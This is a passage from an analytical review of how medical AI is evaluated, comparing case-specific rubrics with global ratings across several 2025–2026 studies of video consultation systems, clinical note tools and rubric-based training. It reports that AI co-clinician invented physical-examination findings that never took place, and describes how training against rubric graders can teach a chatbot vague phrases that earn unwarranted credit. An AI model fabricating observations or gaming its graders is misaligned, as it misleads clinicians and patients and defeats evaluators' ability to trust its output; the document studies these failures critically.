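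Physicians who had no part in writing the rubrics could settle much of this by marking each criterion as essential, useful or unnecessary for the person asking. If physicians' answers meet nearly all the essential criteria, the rubrics include too many criteria that aren't essential. If the answers miss many essential criteria, the team could have the same physicians answer again without time pressure, then ask them whether they left out whatever is still missing to be brief or hadn't thought of it. If they hadn't thought of it, a specialist who doesn't know whether a physician or a model wrote the answer could judge whether the omission would have changed the patient's care.

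## AI co-clinician: both methods used on the same consultations

In a 2026 Google study, the same people filled in a case-specific rubric and a set of global ratings after the same consultations, which allows an unusually direct comparison of the two methods. The study tested AI co-clinician, a research system that sees and talks with patients over live video. Karthikesalingam, Natarajan and Kohli (2026), who announced the system for Google DeepMind, say it could work under a physician's authority. The evaluation is by Shah and colleagues, who also criticize the broad scales borrowed from OSCEs.

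### One consultation, two forms

Shah and colleagues prepared 20 outpatient scenarios in which something the physician sees or hears is critical to the diagnosis. Ten internal medicine residents played the patients. The team wanted people with medical training because some signs appear only when the examiner asks for the right movement, and whoever plays the patient must know how to respond.

Each resident went through a scenario with four different doctors, in random order:

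- a primary care physician, one of three who took part
- AI co-clinician
- GPT-Realtime, OpenAI's model for live speech
- AI co-clinician without its planner, the part that keeps track of what the system still has to find out

Two residents played each of ten scenarios, and one resident played each of the other ten, making 30 consultations for each kind of doctor and 120 in total.

In one scenario, a construction worker complains of pain in his upper back but has torn a tendon in his shoulder. The rubric for this case has 14 criteria, each worth up to two points. Five concern the physical examination, such as guiding him through a test in which he tries to lift his outstretched arm against resistance. Three concern his history and two the diagnosis. Communication, treatment, triage (how urgently he needs care, and where) and red flags (signs of something dangerous) have one criterion each.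 Written descriptions, which rating researchers call anchors, define each score. For red flags, a doctor who fails to ask about them gets 0, one who asks about only some gets 1, and one who systematically rules out all the critical ones gets 2.

The other form, TelePACES, is the same for every patient. It has 16 questions, each rated from 1 to 5. They cover topics such as how clearly the doctor explained things and how sensible the differential diagnosis was (the list of conditions that could explain the symptoms). These are global ratings, although the lowest and highest scores have short descriptions.

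The residents completed both forms immediately after each consultation. They did not know which AI system they had spoken to, but they knew when they had spoken to a physician, so they may have favoured their colleagues on both forms. The halo effect could also have made the results from the two forms more alike than they would have been with separate raters.

### How well two residents agreed

Shah and colleagues used the ten scenarios with two residents to measure reliability. For each part of each form, they compared how the two residents ranked the physicians, AI co-clinician and GPT-Realtime. They used Kendall's tau-b, the version of tau that adjusts for ties. Grouping their results by subject puts the most similar items side by side:

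| Subject | Rubric | TelePACES global ratings |
|---|---|---|
| History | 0.878 | Family history 0.862, past medical history 0.728, review of other symptoms 0.573 |
| Diagnosis | 0.552 | Differential diagnosis 0.710 |
| Treatment | 0.590 | Management plan 0.641 |
| Communication and manner | 0.609 | Nine items, from −0.063 to 0.657 |
| Red flags | 0.713 | No item |
| Physical examination | 0.712 | No item |
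| Triage | 0.545 | No item |
| Whole form | 0.915 | Not reported |

Shah and colleagues conclude that the narrower, anchored rubric items were more reproducible than "several of the broader global ratings". This is true as worded, since the two residents barely agreed on how clearly the doctor explained things (0.144), and their rankings of how well the doctor addressed the patient's concerns were essentially unrelated (−0.063).

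But the rubric has a clear advantage only for communication. For diagnosis and treatment, the residents agreed better on the global ratings. The five TelePACES items on history, diagnosis and management have an average tau of 0.70, slightly above the 0.66 average for the rubric's seven domains. The nine items on communication and manner average 0.33. So agreement seems to have depended at least as much on the subject of the question as on the type of form. Two people can easily differ on whether an explanation was clear, but are less likely to differ on whether a doctor asked about family history, which is close to a matter of fact even when rated from 1 to 5.

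The most impressive figure, 0.915, needs the most caution because it describes a total over many criteria, while every TelePACES figure describes a single question. Adding up items cancels out some of the noise in each, just as averaging several raters does. If one item has a reliability of 0.30, the Spearman-Brown formula gives 14 comparable items a combined reliability of

(14 × 0.30) / (1 + 13 × 0.30) = 4.2 / 4.9 ≈ 0.86.

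This formula was made for a different kind of reliability than tau, so the result is only an illustration. It still shows that much of the gap between 0.915 and the figures for the single ratings could come from adding scores into a total. A fair test would compare the rubric's total with the total of the TelePACES ratings.

### What ten repeated scenarios can show

Three doctors form only three pairs, so one scenario can't say much about agreement. If the published tau is the average over ten scenarios, the following results would produce 0.915:

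| Scenarios | The two residents' rankings | Tau-b in each |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Identical | 1 |
| 1 | One resident ties two doctors, otherwise identical | 0.816 |
| 1 | One pair in opposite order | 0.333 |

One more reversed pair in an otherwise identical scenario would lower the average to 0.848. The difference between the rubric's clinical reasoning (0.552) and the global rating of differential diagnosis (0.710) therefore amounts to little more than two reversed pairs. The data don't show that either method is more reliable for diagnosis.

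The three were also easy to rank, since physicians averaged 85% on the full rubric, AI co-clinician 69% and GPT-Realtime 35%. Two residents with quite different standards would usually put them in the same order. Tau also ignores how strict each resident was, so even a tau of 0.915 doesn't mean that the two residents agreed on whether any of the three was good enough.

When the doctors' scores were closer, tau could be low even if the raters were careful. The rubric's lowest tau is for triage, where the two leading doctors, physicians and AI co-clinician, both averaged 91.7%, so there was little for the residents to agree on. The shoulder rubric also has only one triage criterion, with three possible scores, which produces many ties.

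The two residents also never scored the same consultation. Each played the patient in a new conversation, possibly with a different one of the three physicians. If the AI addressed one resident's concerns and ignored the other's, both could have rated it correctly and still lowered the tau. The figures therefore reflect both how consistently the residents rated and how consistently the AI and physicians performed. A system that never asks about family history will get a low rating for that from everyone, but the clarity of its explanations may actually vary between conversations.

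The table may therefore understate how well raters agree, possibly more for one form than for the other. The team recorded the consultations, so independent physicians could score the same recordings on both forms and separate the two sources of variation. Shah and colleagues recommend several reviewers for future studies.

### The gap behind physicians, on each form

Besides reliability, the study shows how the choice of form can change the impression of an AI system. With both forms converted to a scale from 0% to 100%, Shah and colleagues draw attention to these differences:

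| Item | Form | Physicians | AI co-clinician | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Management plan | Global | 90.0% | 81.7% | 8.3 |
| Differential diagnosis | Global | 84.2% | 73.3% | 10.8 |
| Treatment steps | Rubric | 88.3% | 69.2% | 19.2 |
| Red flags | Rubric | 86.7% | 66.7% | 20.0 |
| Physical examination | Rubric | 73.2% | 51.5% | 21.7 |

The AI fell about twice as far behind the physicians on the rubric's steps for keeping a patient safe as it did on the global ratings in the top two rows. Someone who saw only the global ratings might think the AI was nearly as good as the physicians.

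In the depression scenario, for example, AI co-clinician did not properly screen the patient for self-harm. A doctor can discuss depression warmly, explain it well and suggest a reasonable treatment without asking about self-harm, and no TelePACES item specifically covers red flags. The rubric prompts the rater to check for self-harm screening. With TelePACES, she could mark the doctor down under "management plan" or "patient's welfare", but she would have to notice the omission herself and decide how much it should count.

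Other omissions are harder to judge. In the scenario about unstable angina, a dangerous heart condition, the AI insisted that the patient go to the emergency room but ended the conversation early and didn't name the next tests, such as an ECG or repeated blood tests for heart damage. A patient at home most needed the advice to go, since the hospital would choose the tests, but a physician using the system as an assistant would reasonably want them named. Whether the answer deserves a low score depends on who it is for, so part of the gap on treatment may reflect how much detail the rubric required.

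The AI trailed the physicians by a similar amount overall on the two forms: 18.5 points averaged over the 13 TelePACES items with published scores, and 16.6 points on the whole rubric. Some global ratings showed a much larger gap than anything in the rubric. On past medical history, the AI scored 39.2% and the physicians 92.5%, a gap of 53 points, while the rubric's gap for history taking was only 13 points.

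This is probably because the rubric gives credit only for taking the history that matters in that case, whereas TelePACES scores every doctor on taking a full one. The usual complaint about medical examinations is the opposite, that checklists reward thoroughness while examiners' overall judgement rewards asking the right questions. A general scale can also reward thoroughness if one of its items measures it.

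The differences in the table are also uncertain. The gap for red flags is about nine points larger than the gap for differential diagnosis. But with 30 consultations per doctor, the published confidence intervals imply that this difference is uncertain by roughly 20 points in either direction, assuming the scores vary independently. Ratings by the same resident probably don't vary independently, which would narrow the range somewhat. The split between the forms is therefore plausible and supported by good examples, but not firmly measured.

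Counting wins and ties together gives a more favourable impression of the AI. The Decoder reported that it matched or beat physicians in 68 of 140 areas, which are the 20 scenarios multiplied by the rubric's seven domains. The AI did better in 19 areas, physicians did better in 72, and 49 were ties. Ties are common when a domain may have a single criterion with three possible scores and only one or two residents graded it, so a tie is weak evidence that the two performed equally well.

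### Fluent conversation and missing steps

Shah and colleagues use these results to argue against relying on global ratings to judge medical AI. They accept the older evidence for such ratings, including Regehr and colleagues' 1998 study of surgical residents. But that evidence comes from trained examiners watching human trainees, and an AI system may fail in ways that trainees don't.

A medical student who knows little about a disease usually hesitates, asks questions in an odd order and explains things badly, so an examiner who gives a low rating partly because of the hesitation will often be right. Reviewing the recordings, Shah and colleagues noticed that the physicians' fluency also rose and fell with their confidence about the condition. But AI co-clinician stayed articulate and professional even when it left out important questions. A rater who treats fluency as a sign of competence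 would therefore be misled by the AI much more often than by a student.

The recordings also contained a more worrying failure, which the team calls contextual completion. The AI sometimes reported findings from physical examinations that never took place, including sounds that a doctor can hear only with a stethoscope, apparently because they fitted the expected diagnosis. In the pancreatitis scenario, it inferred a sign of abdominal inflammation without asking the questions needed to confirm it. In another scenario, it told a patient to "follow my finger", although it has no finger. A rater would easily notice that error, but an invented finding can make a consultation sound more thorough, and a rater forming a general impression might even give credit for it.

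A rubric does not automatically prevent this. A criterion such as "assesses tenderness" could earn points for a confidently stated but invented finding if the grader doesn't check what the patient did. Shah and colleagues therefore suggest that systems separate what they observed from what the patient reported and what they inferred, and that evaluators link each conclusion to the evidence for it.

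They also give the example of a text chat in which a patient with a flare-up of chronic lung disease might never mention that he is struggling to breathe, though a physician on video would see it at once. The chat could still be polite and well organised, and receive a high overall rating. A rubric would catch the omission only if its author had included a criterion about breathlessness. The study did not test a text-only system.

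The claim about fluency rests mainly on the team's viewing of the recordings. Five members watched eight videos to develop their themes, and those with clinical training then reviewed the rest. The team did not measure how strongly fluency influenced the residents' ratings. The scores suggest that the residents could often judge manner separately from content on the global form. They gave AI co-clinician 90% for professional explanations and 39% for past medical history. They gave GPT-Realtime 60% for empathy, 36% for differential diagnosis and 41% for the management plan.

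The TelePACES ratings for history thus clearly exposed a fluent but incomplete consultation. The form had no items on red flags or the physical examination, so it could not expose gaps there. The study can't show whether the rubric did better because its criteria were specific and anchored or because it covered more of the things that went wrong.

### A later study with ratings for examination

Another Google team, Nagda, Lee and colleagues (2026), came close to testing this in *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations*. They compared ten primary care physicians with AMIE, a medical AI that also works over live video, on 100 scenarios with professional actors as patients. Twenty other physicians watched the recordings and scored them. Each scenario had a 20-point rubric, with half points for partly met criteria. The general form included two new five-point ratings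 for how well the doctor used the live video to gather information and how well they worked with the patient on a physical examination.

This time, the AI came out ahead of the physicians, and the two forms gave very similar gaps:

| Subject | Rubric: AI and physicians | General ratings: AI and physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Examination | 74% and 47% | Use of video 77% and 51%, guided examination 72% and 39% |
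| Treatment | 79% and 67% | Management plan 79% and 68% |
| Diagnosis | 90% and 76% | Appropriate differential 89% and 80%, comprehensive differential 88% and 73% |
| Communication | 85% and 68% | Clear explanation 94% and 77%, empathy 82% and 71% |

Once the general form covered the examination, it showed about as large a difference as the rubric did. In the earlier study, the treatment gap was more than twice as large on the rubric as on the global form, but here it was almost the same on both (12 and 11 points). This supports the idea that the items on a form matter more than whether it is specific to the case.

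A single evaluator scored all the consultations for a given scenario on both forms, so the study can't show whether two evaluators would have agreed, and that person's overall impression may have shaped both sets of scores. The evaluators were not told which doctor was the AI, but its synthetic voice would have revealed it. The two studies used different AI systems and different physicians, which may explain why the AI lost in one and won in the other.

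One version of AMIE was limited to text chat, so it could not see the patient. Evaluators gave it 30% for its use of live video, against 51% for the physicians. On the rubric's points for perception and examination, it scored 41%, close to the physicians' 47%. The rubric may have been too generous here. In the published example, about a patient with an inflamed stomach, one of the four points in this domain is for noting that there is no severe distress or alarming symptom, which a doctor can partly establish by asking.

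Nagda and colleagues recommend using both kinds of form. They expect case-specific rubrics to reveal finer differences as AI systems approach the maximum score on general measures. That may well happen, but their results don't test it, because the physicians and the AI differed enough for both forms to detect the difference.

A rubric's total score can also hide a vital omission. In the stomach scenario, screening for red flags is worth one point out of 20, so a doctor who skips it can still score 95%. In the shoulder scenario from the earlier study, a doctor who never rules out a heart attack can score 26 out of 28, or 93%. Neither rubric has a penalty or a minimum requirement for red flags. For the patient with depression, a reader would need the separate red-flag score to learn that the doctor had not properly asked about self-harm.

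## Clinical notes: rubrics checked against their authors' overall judgement

Canvas Medical, which makes medical records software, tested rubrics against the overall judgement of the clinicians who wrote them. One drawback for the question of health answers is that the study covers visit notes, the records clinicians keep of appointments. A visit note gives the patient no advice, and a grader can check it against a transcript of the conversation. The other drawback is that Canvas was evaluating its own product. It paid for the clinicians' work, and its employees and contractors ran the analysis.

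The product, Hyperscribe, turns the conversation at an appointment into entries in the patient's chart. The team's *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* reports how closely the rubrics agree. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes the costs and how the company used the rubrics to improve Hyperscribe.

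### How a rubric was accepted

The study has 823 cases. Of these, 736 come from real appointments with 168 patients, and OpenAI's o3 model generated the other 87. Twenty clinicians took part. For each case, a clinician read the transcript and the patient's history, then three to five notes by different versions of Hyperscribe. The clinician picked the best and worst notes by overall judgement and wrote a rubric, typically with about five criteria, weighted by clinical importance. A second clinician independently did the same.

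A model grader then scored the best note and the worst note three times each. The team accepted the rubric only if

lowest score of the best note > highest score of the worst note.

For example, a rubric passes if the best note scores 90, 85 and 88 in three runs and the worst note scores 60, 70 and 65, because the best note's lowest score (85) is higher than the worst note's highest (70). If the grader had given the worst note 86 in one of the runs, the rubric would have failed, even though the best note would still have scored much higher on average.

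With an accepted rubric, a model grader can reproduce the rubric author's preference between those two notes. A vague criterion, a badly chosen weight or a criterion that the grader misreads can make the wrong note win, and the team could use this check to find such problems before applying the rubric to new notes.

But the check can't show that a clinician's preference was right. If a note contains an invented examination finding, like those AI co-clinician sometimes reported, a clinician who doesn't notice may rank the note first and write a criterion that rewards the finding, and her rubric will still pass. The check also doesn't require the two clinicians to prefer the same notes, so if one likes full notes and the other likes short ones, both can write rubrics that pass.

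A stricter check would use notes that weren't used to write the rubric. In *From Feedback to Checklists*, Zhou, Giorgi and colleagues (2025) did this at Abridge, another company with an AI note-taking product. They had a model turn users' feedback on about 22,000 appointments into a general 25-question checklist for the part of a note that covers diagnosis and treatment. They then scored 109 pairs of notes where at least two of the company's clinical experts had agreed which note was better. The preferred notes scored significantly higher on this checklist, but not on a 10-question checklist that a model had written without the feedback.

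The Abridge team also deliberately added faults to good notes. Repeating sentences or shuffling their order significantly lowered scores on the 25-question checklist but not on the shorter one. The extra questions may explain some of that advantage, and Abridge, like Canvas, used its own data. Still, adding faults tests validity better than preferences do, because the researchers already know which note is worse without asking anyone.

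### Why the 82.9-point gap is partly built in

On the accepted rubrics, the best note beat the worst by a median of 82.9 percentage points. This gap is partly a result of selection, because the team kept only rubrics that scored the best note higher. The clinicians wrote 5,797 rubrics, of which 3,060 (53%) passed. The team used 1,646 of those, two for each case.

That is about 3.5 rubrics per clinician for each case, so many clinicians evidently made several attempts. If a rubric gave the two notes clearly different scores, it would put the best note first about half the time even if it were unrelated to its author's preference. With three such rubrics, the chance that at least one passes is 7 in 8. The clinicians' rubrics were surely better than chance, since random criteria would rarely produce such a wide gap, but passing the check is by itself weak evidence that a rubric reflects its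 author's preference.

The clinicians also wrote their criteria after seeing both notes, which probably widened the gap. If a rubric has five equally weighted criteria, and the best note meets all five while the worst meets three, the gap is 40 points. If the clinician drops the three criteria that both notes meet, the gap grows to 100 points, although the notes are the same. The dropped criteria might be the most important ones, such as recording the right diagnosis.

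The acceptance rule therefore favours criteria on which the two notes differ, whether or not the difference matters to the patient. One clinician said that in some cases it felt like finding "a distinction without a difference" to satisfy the scoring system. Clinicians also found it hard to turn treatment plans into criteria, and one said the rubrics tended to be very generic.

Researchers use similar filters outside medicine. *OpenRubrics* (2025) treats a rubric as reliable only if it reproduces people's preferences between answers. In *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026), a model checks whether each rubric picks out the output already known to be preferred. On the first attempt, 87% of the rubrics passed, and the team discarded fewer than 4% after up to five revisions. When a model can keep revising a rubric until it fits a known preference, nearly every rubric passes, including bad ones.

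### Agreement fell as the notes improved

Because two clinicians wrote rubrics for each case, the team could also test whether both rubrics ranked new notes in the same order. It ran seven versions of Hyperscribe on all the cases. Each version wrote ten notes per case, five with OpenAI's models and five with Anthropic's, and a model grader scored every note on every rubric. The last two columns give the median Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated:

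| Version | Main change | Median score | Two clinicians' rubrics | A clinician's and a model's rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Starting point | 84.0% | 0.55 | 0.39 |
| 2 | Prompts and guardrails | 83.9% | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| 3 | Structured parameters | 83.6% | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| 4 | Detection by section of the note | 83.3% | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| 5 | Newer AI models | 94.7% | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| 6 | Smaller models for simple steps | 94.8% | 0.43 | 0.46 |
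| 7 | Shorter prompts | 94.3% | 0.42 | 0.42 |

If there are no ties, a tau of 0.55 means that the two rubrics put about 35 of the 45 pairs of notes in the same order, and a tau of 0.38 means about 31.

Even the early figures are modest. The same model grader applied both rubrics, so differences in how two clinicians would read a note played no part. The disagreement comes mostly from the rubrics, in which two clinicians who had read the same transcript and history set noticeably different standards for a good note.

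Some of the agreement could also arise just from both rubrics scoring one company's models higher. If both put all five notes from that company's models above the other five, and ordered the notes within each group at random, tau would average 25/45, or 0.56, which is enough to reach the early figures.

Agreement between clinicians' rubrics dropped at version 5, when newer AI models raised the median score from 83% to 95% and at least a quarter of the notes had a perfect score. This is a ceiling effect. When scores bunch together at the top of the scale, there is little difference between notes for two rubrics to agree on.

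In an invented example, two rubrics, each with five equally weighted criteria, are used to score the same ten notes. Both rubrics give note 3 a score of 80%. The first also gives note 7 80%, the second also gives note 5 80%, and all other scores are 100%. The rubrics agree on eight notes and differ by only one criterion on the other two, but tau, adjusted for ties, is only 0.375, about as low as the clinicians' figure for version 5. If the rubrics had marked down two entirely different pairs of notes, tau would be −0.25.

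The Canvas team concludes that the ranking task became harder and that the clinicians did not become less consistent. This is probably right, but the rubrics may have contributed to the ceiling, because they can't penalize faults the clinicians didn't foresee. The clinicians wrote their criteria while looking at particular notes, and newer AI models may make different mistakes. Longer rubrics would help to distinguish between good notes. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026), a study of rubrics written by models, used only HealthBench rubrics with at least ten criteria, partly to reduce ties.

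Comments from clinicians who used Hyperscribe at work provide some independent evidence that its notes improved. Between September and December 2025, the share of comments reporting errors fell from 79% to 30%, while the share containing praise rose from 14% to 45%. There were only 107 comments, all from early users. Some described problems that grading notes with a rubric would never reveal, such as a recording that a clinician had paused and then could not stop.

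### Do a model's rubrics match the clinicians'?

The o3 model also wrote one rubric for each case, which did not have to pass the test with the best and worst notes. For the first four versions of Hyperscribe, agreement (tau) between the model's rubrics and the clinicians' was 0.34 to 0.44, below the 0.47 to 0.57 between two clinicians. For the last three versions, it was 0.42 to 0.46, while agreement between clinicians had fallen to 0.38 to 0.43. The Canvas team says that the model's agreement with clinicians now "matched or exceeded" the clinicians' agreement with each other.

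That is true of the last three versions, but mostly because agreement between clinicians fell. On average, tau between clinicians fell by about 0.12, from 0.53 to 0.41, while tau between clinicians and the model rose by 0.06, from 0.38 to 0.44, so about two-thirds of the change in the gap came from the drop between clinicians. The highest tau between clinicians and the model, 0.46, is still below the lowest tau between clinicians from before the ceiling effect, 0.47.

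Shah and colleagues at Canvas argue that the ceiling effect can't be the whole explanation, because it should have lowered the model's agreement with clinicians too. That is a fair point, but they attribute the rise to the model writing better rubrics, which is hard to reconcile with their own cost accounting. They list the 823 model-written rubrics as a single upfront expense, with one rubric per case. If they used the same rubrics to grade all seven versions, only the notes changed between versions.

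The rise may have other causes. The remaining faults in the newer notes may be general ones that a model's rubric is likely to cover. The model's rubrics may also have had more criteria than the clinicians' and therefore fewer ties. The rise is also small and uneven, with tau higher for version 3 (0.44) than for version 7 (0.42).

The model has a similarly small lead on a second measure. In the last three versions, a note's place in the ranking of ten differed by about 1.8 positions between a clinician's rubric and the model's, and by about 2.0 between two clinicians' rubrics. Two random rankings without ties would differ by 3.3 positions on average.

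Even a clear lead in agreement would not show that the model writes better rubrics, because a rubric of obvious criteria can agree fairly well with everyone's. If two clinicians each add an unusual but important criterion, their rubrics will agree less with each other, though both may be better. The Canvas team accepts that its finding is about how rubrics rank notes and does not show that the rubrics are clinically equivalent. A more direct test would score the clinicians' best and worst notes with the model's rubrics and count how often the best note scores higher.

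The evidence for model-written rubrics is weaker on health answers. Tkachenko and colleagues used several methods to generate rubrics for HealthBench conversations, then compared how the generated rubrics and the physicians' rubrics ranked answers from eight models. The best method reached an average Spearman rank correlation of only 0.388. Spearman's correlation is usually higher than tau for the same rankings, so the agreement is probably lower than in the Canvas study. HealthBench has one physician-written rubric per conversation, so it can't show how well two physicians' rubrics would have agreed. They recommend that experts always review and improve model-written rubrics.

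A bad rubric can also mislead people who would otherwise judge well. In *RubricBench* (2026), which covers general tasks, two people used rubrics to choose the better of two answers in 100 cases. They chose correctly 92% of the time with rubrics written by people, but only 61% with rubrics written by Google's Gemini. Guessing would give 50%. The benchmark contains deliberately difficult examples, so the gap may be smaller on ordinary ones.

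### What the rubrics cost

o3 wrote its 823 rubrics for about $14, or $0.02 each. The Canvas team puts the cost of a clinician's rubric at $29.50, for 17.7 minutes of work at $100 an hour. It calculated the time by dividing 919 hours, including training, by 3,108 validated rubrics. But the study used only 1,646 of the clinicians' rubrics, so each one used took about 33 minutes and cost about $56.

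At $100 an hour, the clinicians' time comes to roughly $92,000. Writing and scoring the notes for all seven versions cost about $25,000 in AI model fees, and would have cost about the same whoever wrote the rubrics.

The clinicians' rubrics seem to need less clinician time once reuse is taken into account. Each rubric was used to grade 70 notes, ten from each of seven versions, which works out at about 29 seconds of a clinician's time per note. A clinician rating every note herself would need longer than that just to read the transcript, which has a median length of 419 words. Most of this saving disappears if a team grades only a few answers per case or has to rewrite its rubrics for each new version.

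The Canvas team recommends using cheap model-written rubrics for routine testing on many cases, and clinicians' rubrics as the standard for checking the model-written ones. For this to keep working, clinicians would have to add harder criteria as the notes improve, because a rubric that gives most notes 100% is a poor standard for checking another.

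## Whether rubric scores follow correctness better than overall ratings

Two physicians can agree on a grade and both be wrong. If both learned as students that a cold bath is good for a fever, both would accept a chatbot's advice that a parent give a feverish child one, whether they gave an overall rating or wrote a rubric. To test which method follows medical correctness better, researchers therefore need answers whose errors they have identified independently of the raters.

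### What a fair test needs

Researchers can test this by planting one error in a sound answer and asking specialists who won't grade anything to confirm that the error could harm a patient. Some physicians then grade the answers with a rubric, while others give overall ratings. Each physician should see only one version of an answer, because anyone who reads both will spot the difference. Whoever writes the rubric must not know which errors will be planted. Both groups also need the same time and reference material, since a physician who has just read the correct dose can more easily spot a wrong one with either method.

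The result can be a single number, the paired AUROC. It is the share of pairs in which the sound version scores higher than the faulty one, with half credit for ties:

AUROC = (wins + ties / 2) / pairs

If the sound version scores higher in 35 of 100 pairs, ties in 50 and scores lower in 15, the AUROC is (35 + 25)/100, or 0.60, because each tie counts as half. A coin toss would give 0.50, and so would a method that always gave both versions the same score.

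Experiments with model graders can approximate parts of this design, because a model can grade thousands of answers and can grade each version with no record of the other. But these experiments show only how a rubric affects models' grades. A rubric may help physicians less than models because physicians already know the medicine, or more because it stops them from skimming.

### What a rubric adds to a model's rating

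Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, built 3,027 pairs of answers to HealthBench questions. One in each pair was an ideal answer that clinicians had vetted. OpenAI's o3 wrote the other by making the ideal answer worse, for example by removing a warning or adding outdated information, and people checked that it was worse. Model graders of several sizes then rated every answer from 1 to 10, with and without a case-specific rubric. With the rubric, graders of every size gave the better answer the higher rating more often, and the smallest models improved the most. Clinicians had no part in this comparison beyond vetting the ideal answers.

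Some of the worse answers were only less clear or less kind, so the pairs test more than correctness. The screening also removed any answer with dangerous advice, so the experiment can't show whether a rubric helps a grader catch the most serious errors.

The graders also had different information. The model that wrote the best rubrics was given a reference answer, presumably the vetted answer that was the better one in the pair, while graders without a rubric saw no reference. A fairer comparison uses rubrics written without a reference, which also beat plain ratings, but by less.

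A second experiment helps to separate the effect of the information from the effect of the rubric. The team trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, by rewarding it for answers that GPT-4o-mini rated highly. They varied what GPT-4o-mini could see when it gave its rating, then tested the trained models on 1,000 other HealthBench conversations:

| What the grader saw besides the question and answer | HealthBench score of the trained model |
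|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A model's rubric, written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A physician's rubric | 34.8% |
| A model's rubric, written from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Giving a grader a reference answer but no rubric produced 7.8 of the 12 points between the top and bottom rows, or about two-thirds of the best rubric's benefit.

In every row, the grader gave one overall rating. The team also had the grader check each criterion separately and added up the points, as HealthBench does. Overall, this worked less well than showing the grader the full rubric and asking for a single rating. The result supports using rubrics to guide an overall judgement more than it supports adding up points.

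These scores are partly circular, because HealthBench grades by rubric, which favours a model trained to satisfy rubrics. Gunjal and colleagues avoided this problem by using GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions with known answers. Training with rubrics beat training with plain ratings there by up to 7% in relative terms, so the gain doesn't come only from practice at satisfying rubrics. However, these questions test science rather than advice to patients. LiveMedBench also compares rubrics and overall ratings using one model grader, but it judges them against physicians' scores rather than known errors, so it doesn't establish which follows correctness better.

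### Planted errors that leave the score unchanged

Farrow and colleagues used known errors more directly. They started with 490 medical questions from MedHallu, a dataset that gives each question a correct answer and a plausible false one. Three models graded both answers with three kinds of rubric: a generic list for all questions, rubrics that described in general terms what each question required, and rubrics that named the specific facts an answer should contain.

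Graders separated true answers from false ones better when the rubric was more specific, and the choice of grading model mattered less. With a generic rubric, the grader has to rely on its own medical knowledge, much as it does when giving an overall rating. On the hardest false answers, the most specific rubrics had an AUROC of 0.792. Deleting the criteria that check particular medical facts lowered the AUROC to 0.662 and raised the share of tied scores from 3.6% to 39%.

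This is good evidence that naming a fact in a rubric makes a model grader check it. But the most specific rubrics were based on the background knowledge that MedHallu supplies for each question, which provided unusually direct access to the correct answer. A physician writing a rubric for a patient's question has to guess which facts a chatbot will get wrong.

The team's main experiment is closer to real use. The o3 model answered questions from HealthBench, HealthBench Professional and LiveMedBench, and another model planted one error in each copy of an answer without consulting the rubric. The 13 types of error included a wrong dose, an invented study and a drug the patient must not take. Each benchmark's model grader then used its rubric to score the original and altered answers.

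On all three benchmarks, the original answer and the version with an error most often tied. Some answers scored higher with the error than without it. The AUROC was highest on HealthBench, at 0.599, and close to chance on HealthBench Professional. On HealthBench, the original answer scored higher in most pairs for only three of the 13 types of error. Criteria written for one question did better than generic ones (0.61 against 0.54), but neither did well.

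Nobody had verified the original answers, so they may have contained other mistakes. Those mistakes wouldn't explain the ties, because both versions shared them and differed only in the planted error.

Twelve clinical reviewers, including five doctors, examined 117 of the HealthBench pairs and judged in 80.3% of their reviews that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment. They checked whether the errors mattered but didn't grade the answers, so the experiment shows how models grade with rubrics, not how physicians do. It also doesn't show that overall ratings would have done better. Farrow and colleagues cite an earlier study by Doddapaneni and others, in which models judging pairs of answers missed the effect of planted flaws more than half the time.

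### Looking for something that isn't there

Rubrics have their clearest advantage over overall ratings in catching omissions. A missing question about self-harm is harder to notice than a wrong dose, which a careful reader can find in the text. *For the record*, a review of AI-drafted clinical notes, reports that omissions may be particularly hard for clinicians to identify because they have to recognise what is absent. When a criterion names the missing item, the rater knows what to look for, which may be why AI co-clinician's missed safety steps were easier to see on the case-specific rubrics than on the global ratings.

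A criterion also helps when the physician who wrote it foresaw a particular mistake. In the planted-error experiment, rubrics often covered wrong treatments and advice to wait when a patient needed care. Physicians can anticipate these errors from the question. If a patient describes crushing chest pain, almost any physician would write a criterion about calling an ambulance.

Model graders sometimes give a high score for a criterion even though the answer lacks the required information. *MetaRubric* (2026), a paper on training models with rubrics, calls this failure vacuous credit. For example, a chatbot might tell a parent to "watch carefully for warning signs" without naming any, and the grader could still mark the criterion "lists the warning signs" as met. If training rewards such phrases, the chatbot will learn to use them.

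### A perfect score with a dangerous dose

An answer that earns all 18 points on the fever rubric would still earn all 18 if it added the sentence "Give her 1,000 mg of paracetamol every four hours," because no criterion mentions the dose. That amount is about five times a normal single dose for a three-year-old, and repeating it all day could destroy her liver.

Farrow and colleagues show a real case of this kind, in which the same rubric and grader gave indistinguishable scores to a safe instruction and a hundredfold overdose.

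Added errors are a particular problem because someone writing a rubric can list what a good answer needs, but not every drug, dose and extra diagnosis that a chatbot might mention. Wrong doses and wrong thresholds for treatment were among the errors that the benchmarks' rubrics detected worst, although the clinical reviewers agreed unanimously that these types of error mattered.

The rubric score will not reflect the overdose in the paracetamol answer. A physician giving an overall rating could give the answer 1 out of 5, but only if she notices the sentence containing the overdose. A fair test with physicians would measure how often they notice it.

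### Criteria that are wrong

A rubric can also penalise a correct answer. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a project to adapt HealthBench for Japan, had physicians review its localised rubrics, and they flagged 67 items. Roughly a third of the problems came from the original English criteria. Some criteria were duplicates or unfinished, and others gave points for something they should have penalised.

One user, aged 50 with no family history of cancer, asks which screenings to have. In the rubric for this question, two criteria worth 7 points each reward listing checks for other conditions, such as hearing and vision, and giving general lifestyle advice. Four others penalise straying from the question. The same sentence can therefore both earn and lose points, so the score would be hard to interpret even if raters agreed on every criterion.

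In another case, about leg cramps, reviewers questioned the evidence for two criteria. One rewards naming low calcium, magnesium or potassium as a cause, and the other deducts 7 points for recommending cold. The team kept both and added notes. The 67 items show what kinds of defects exist, but not how common they are across HealthBench.

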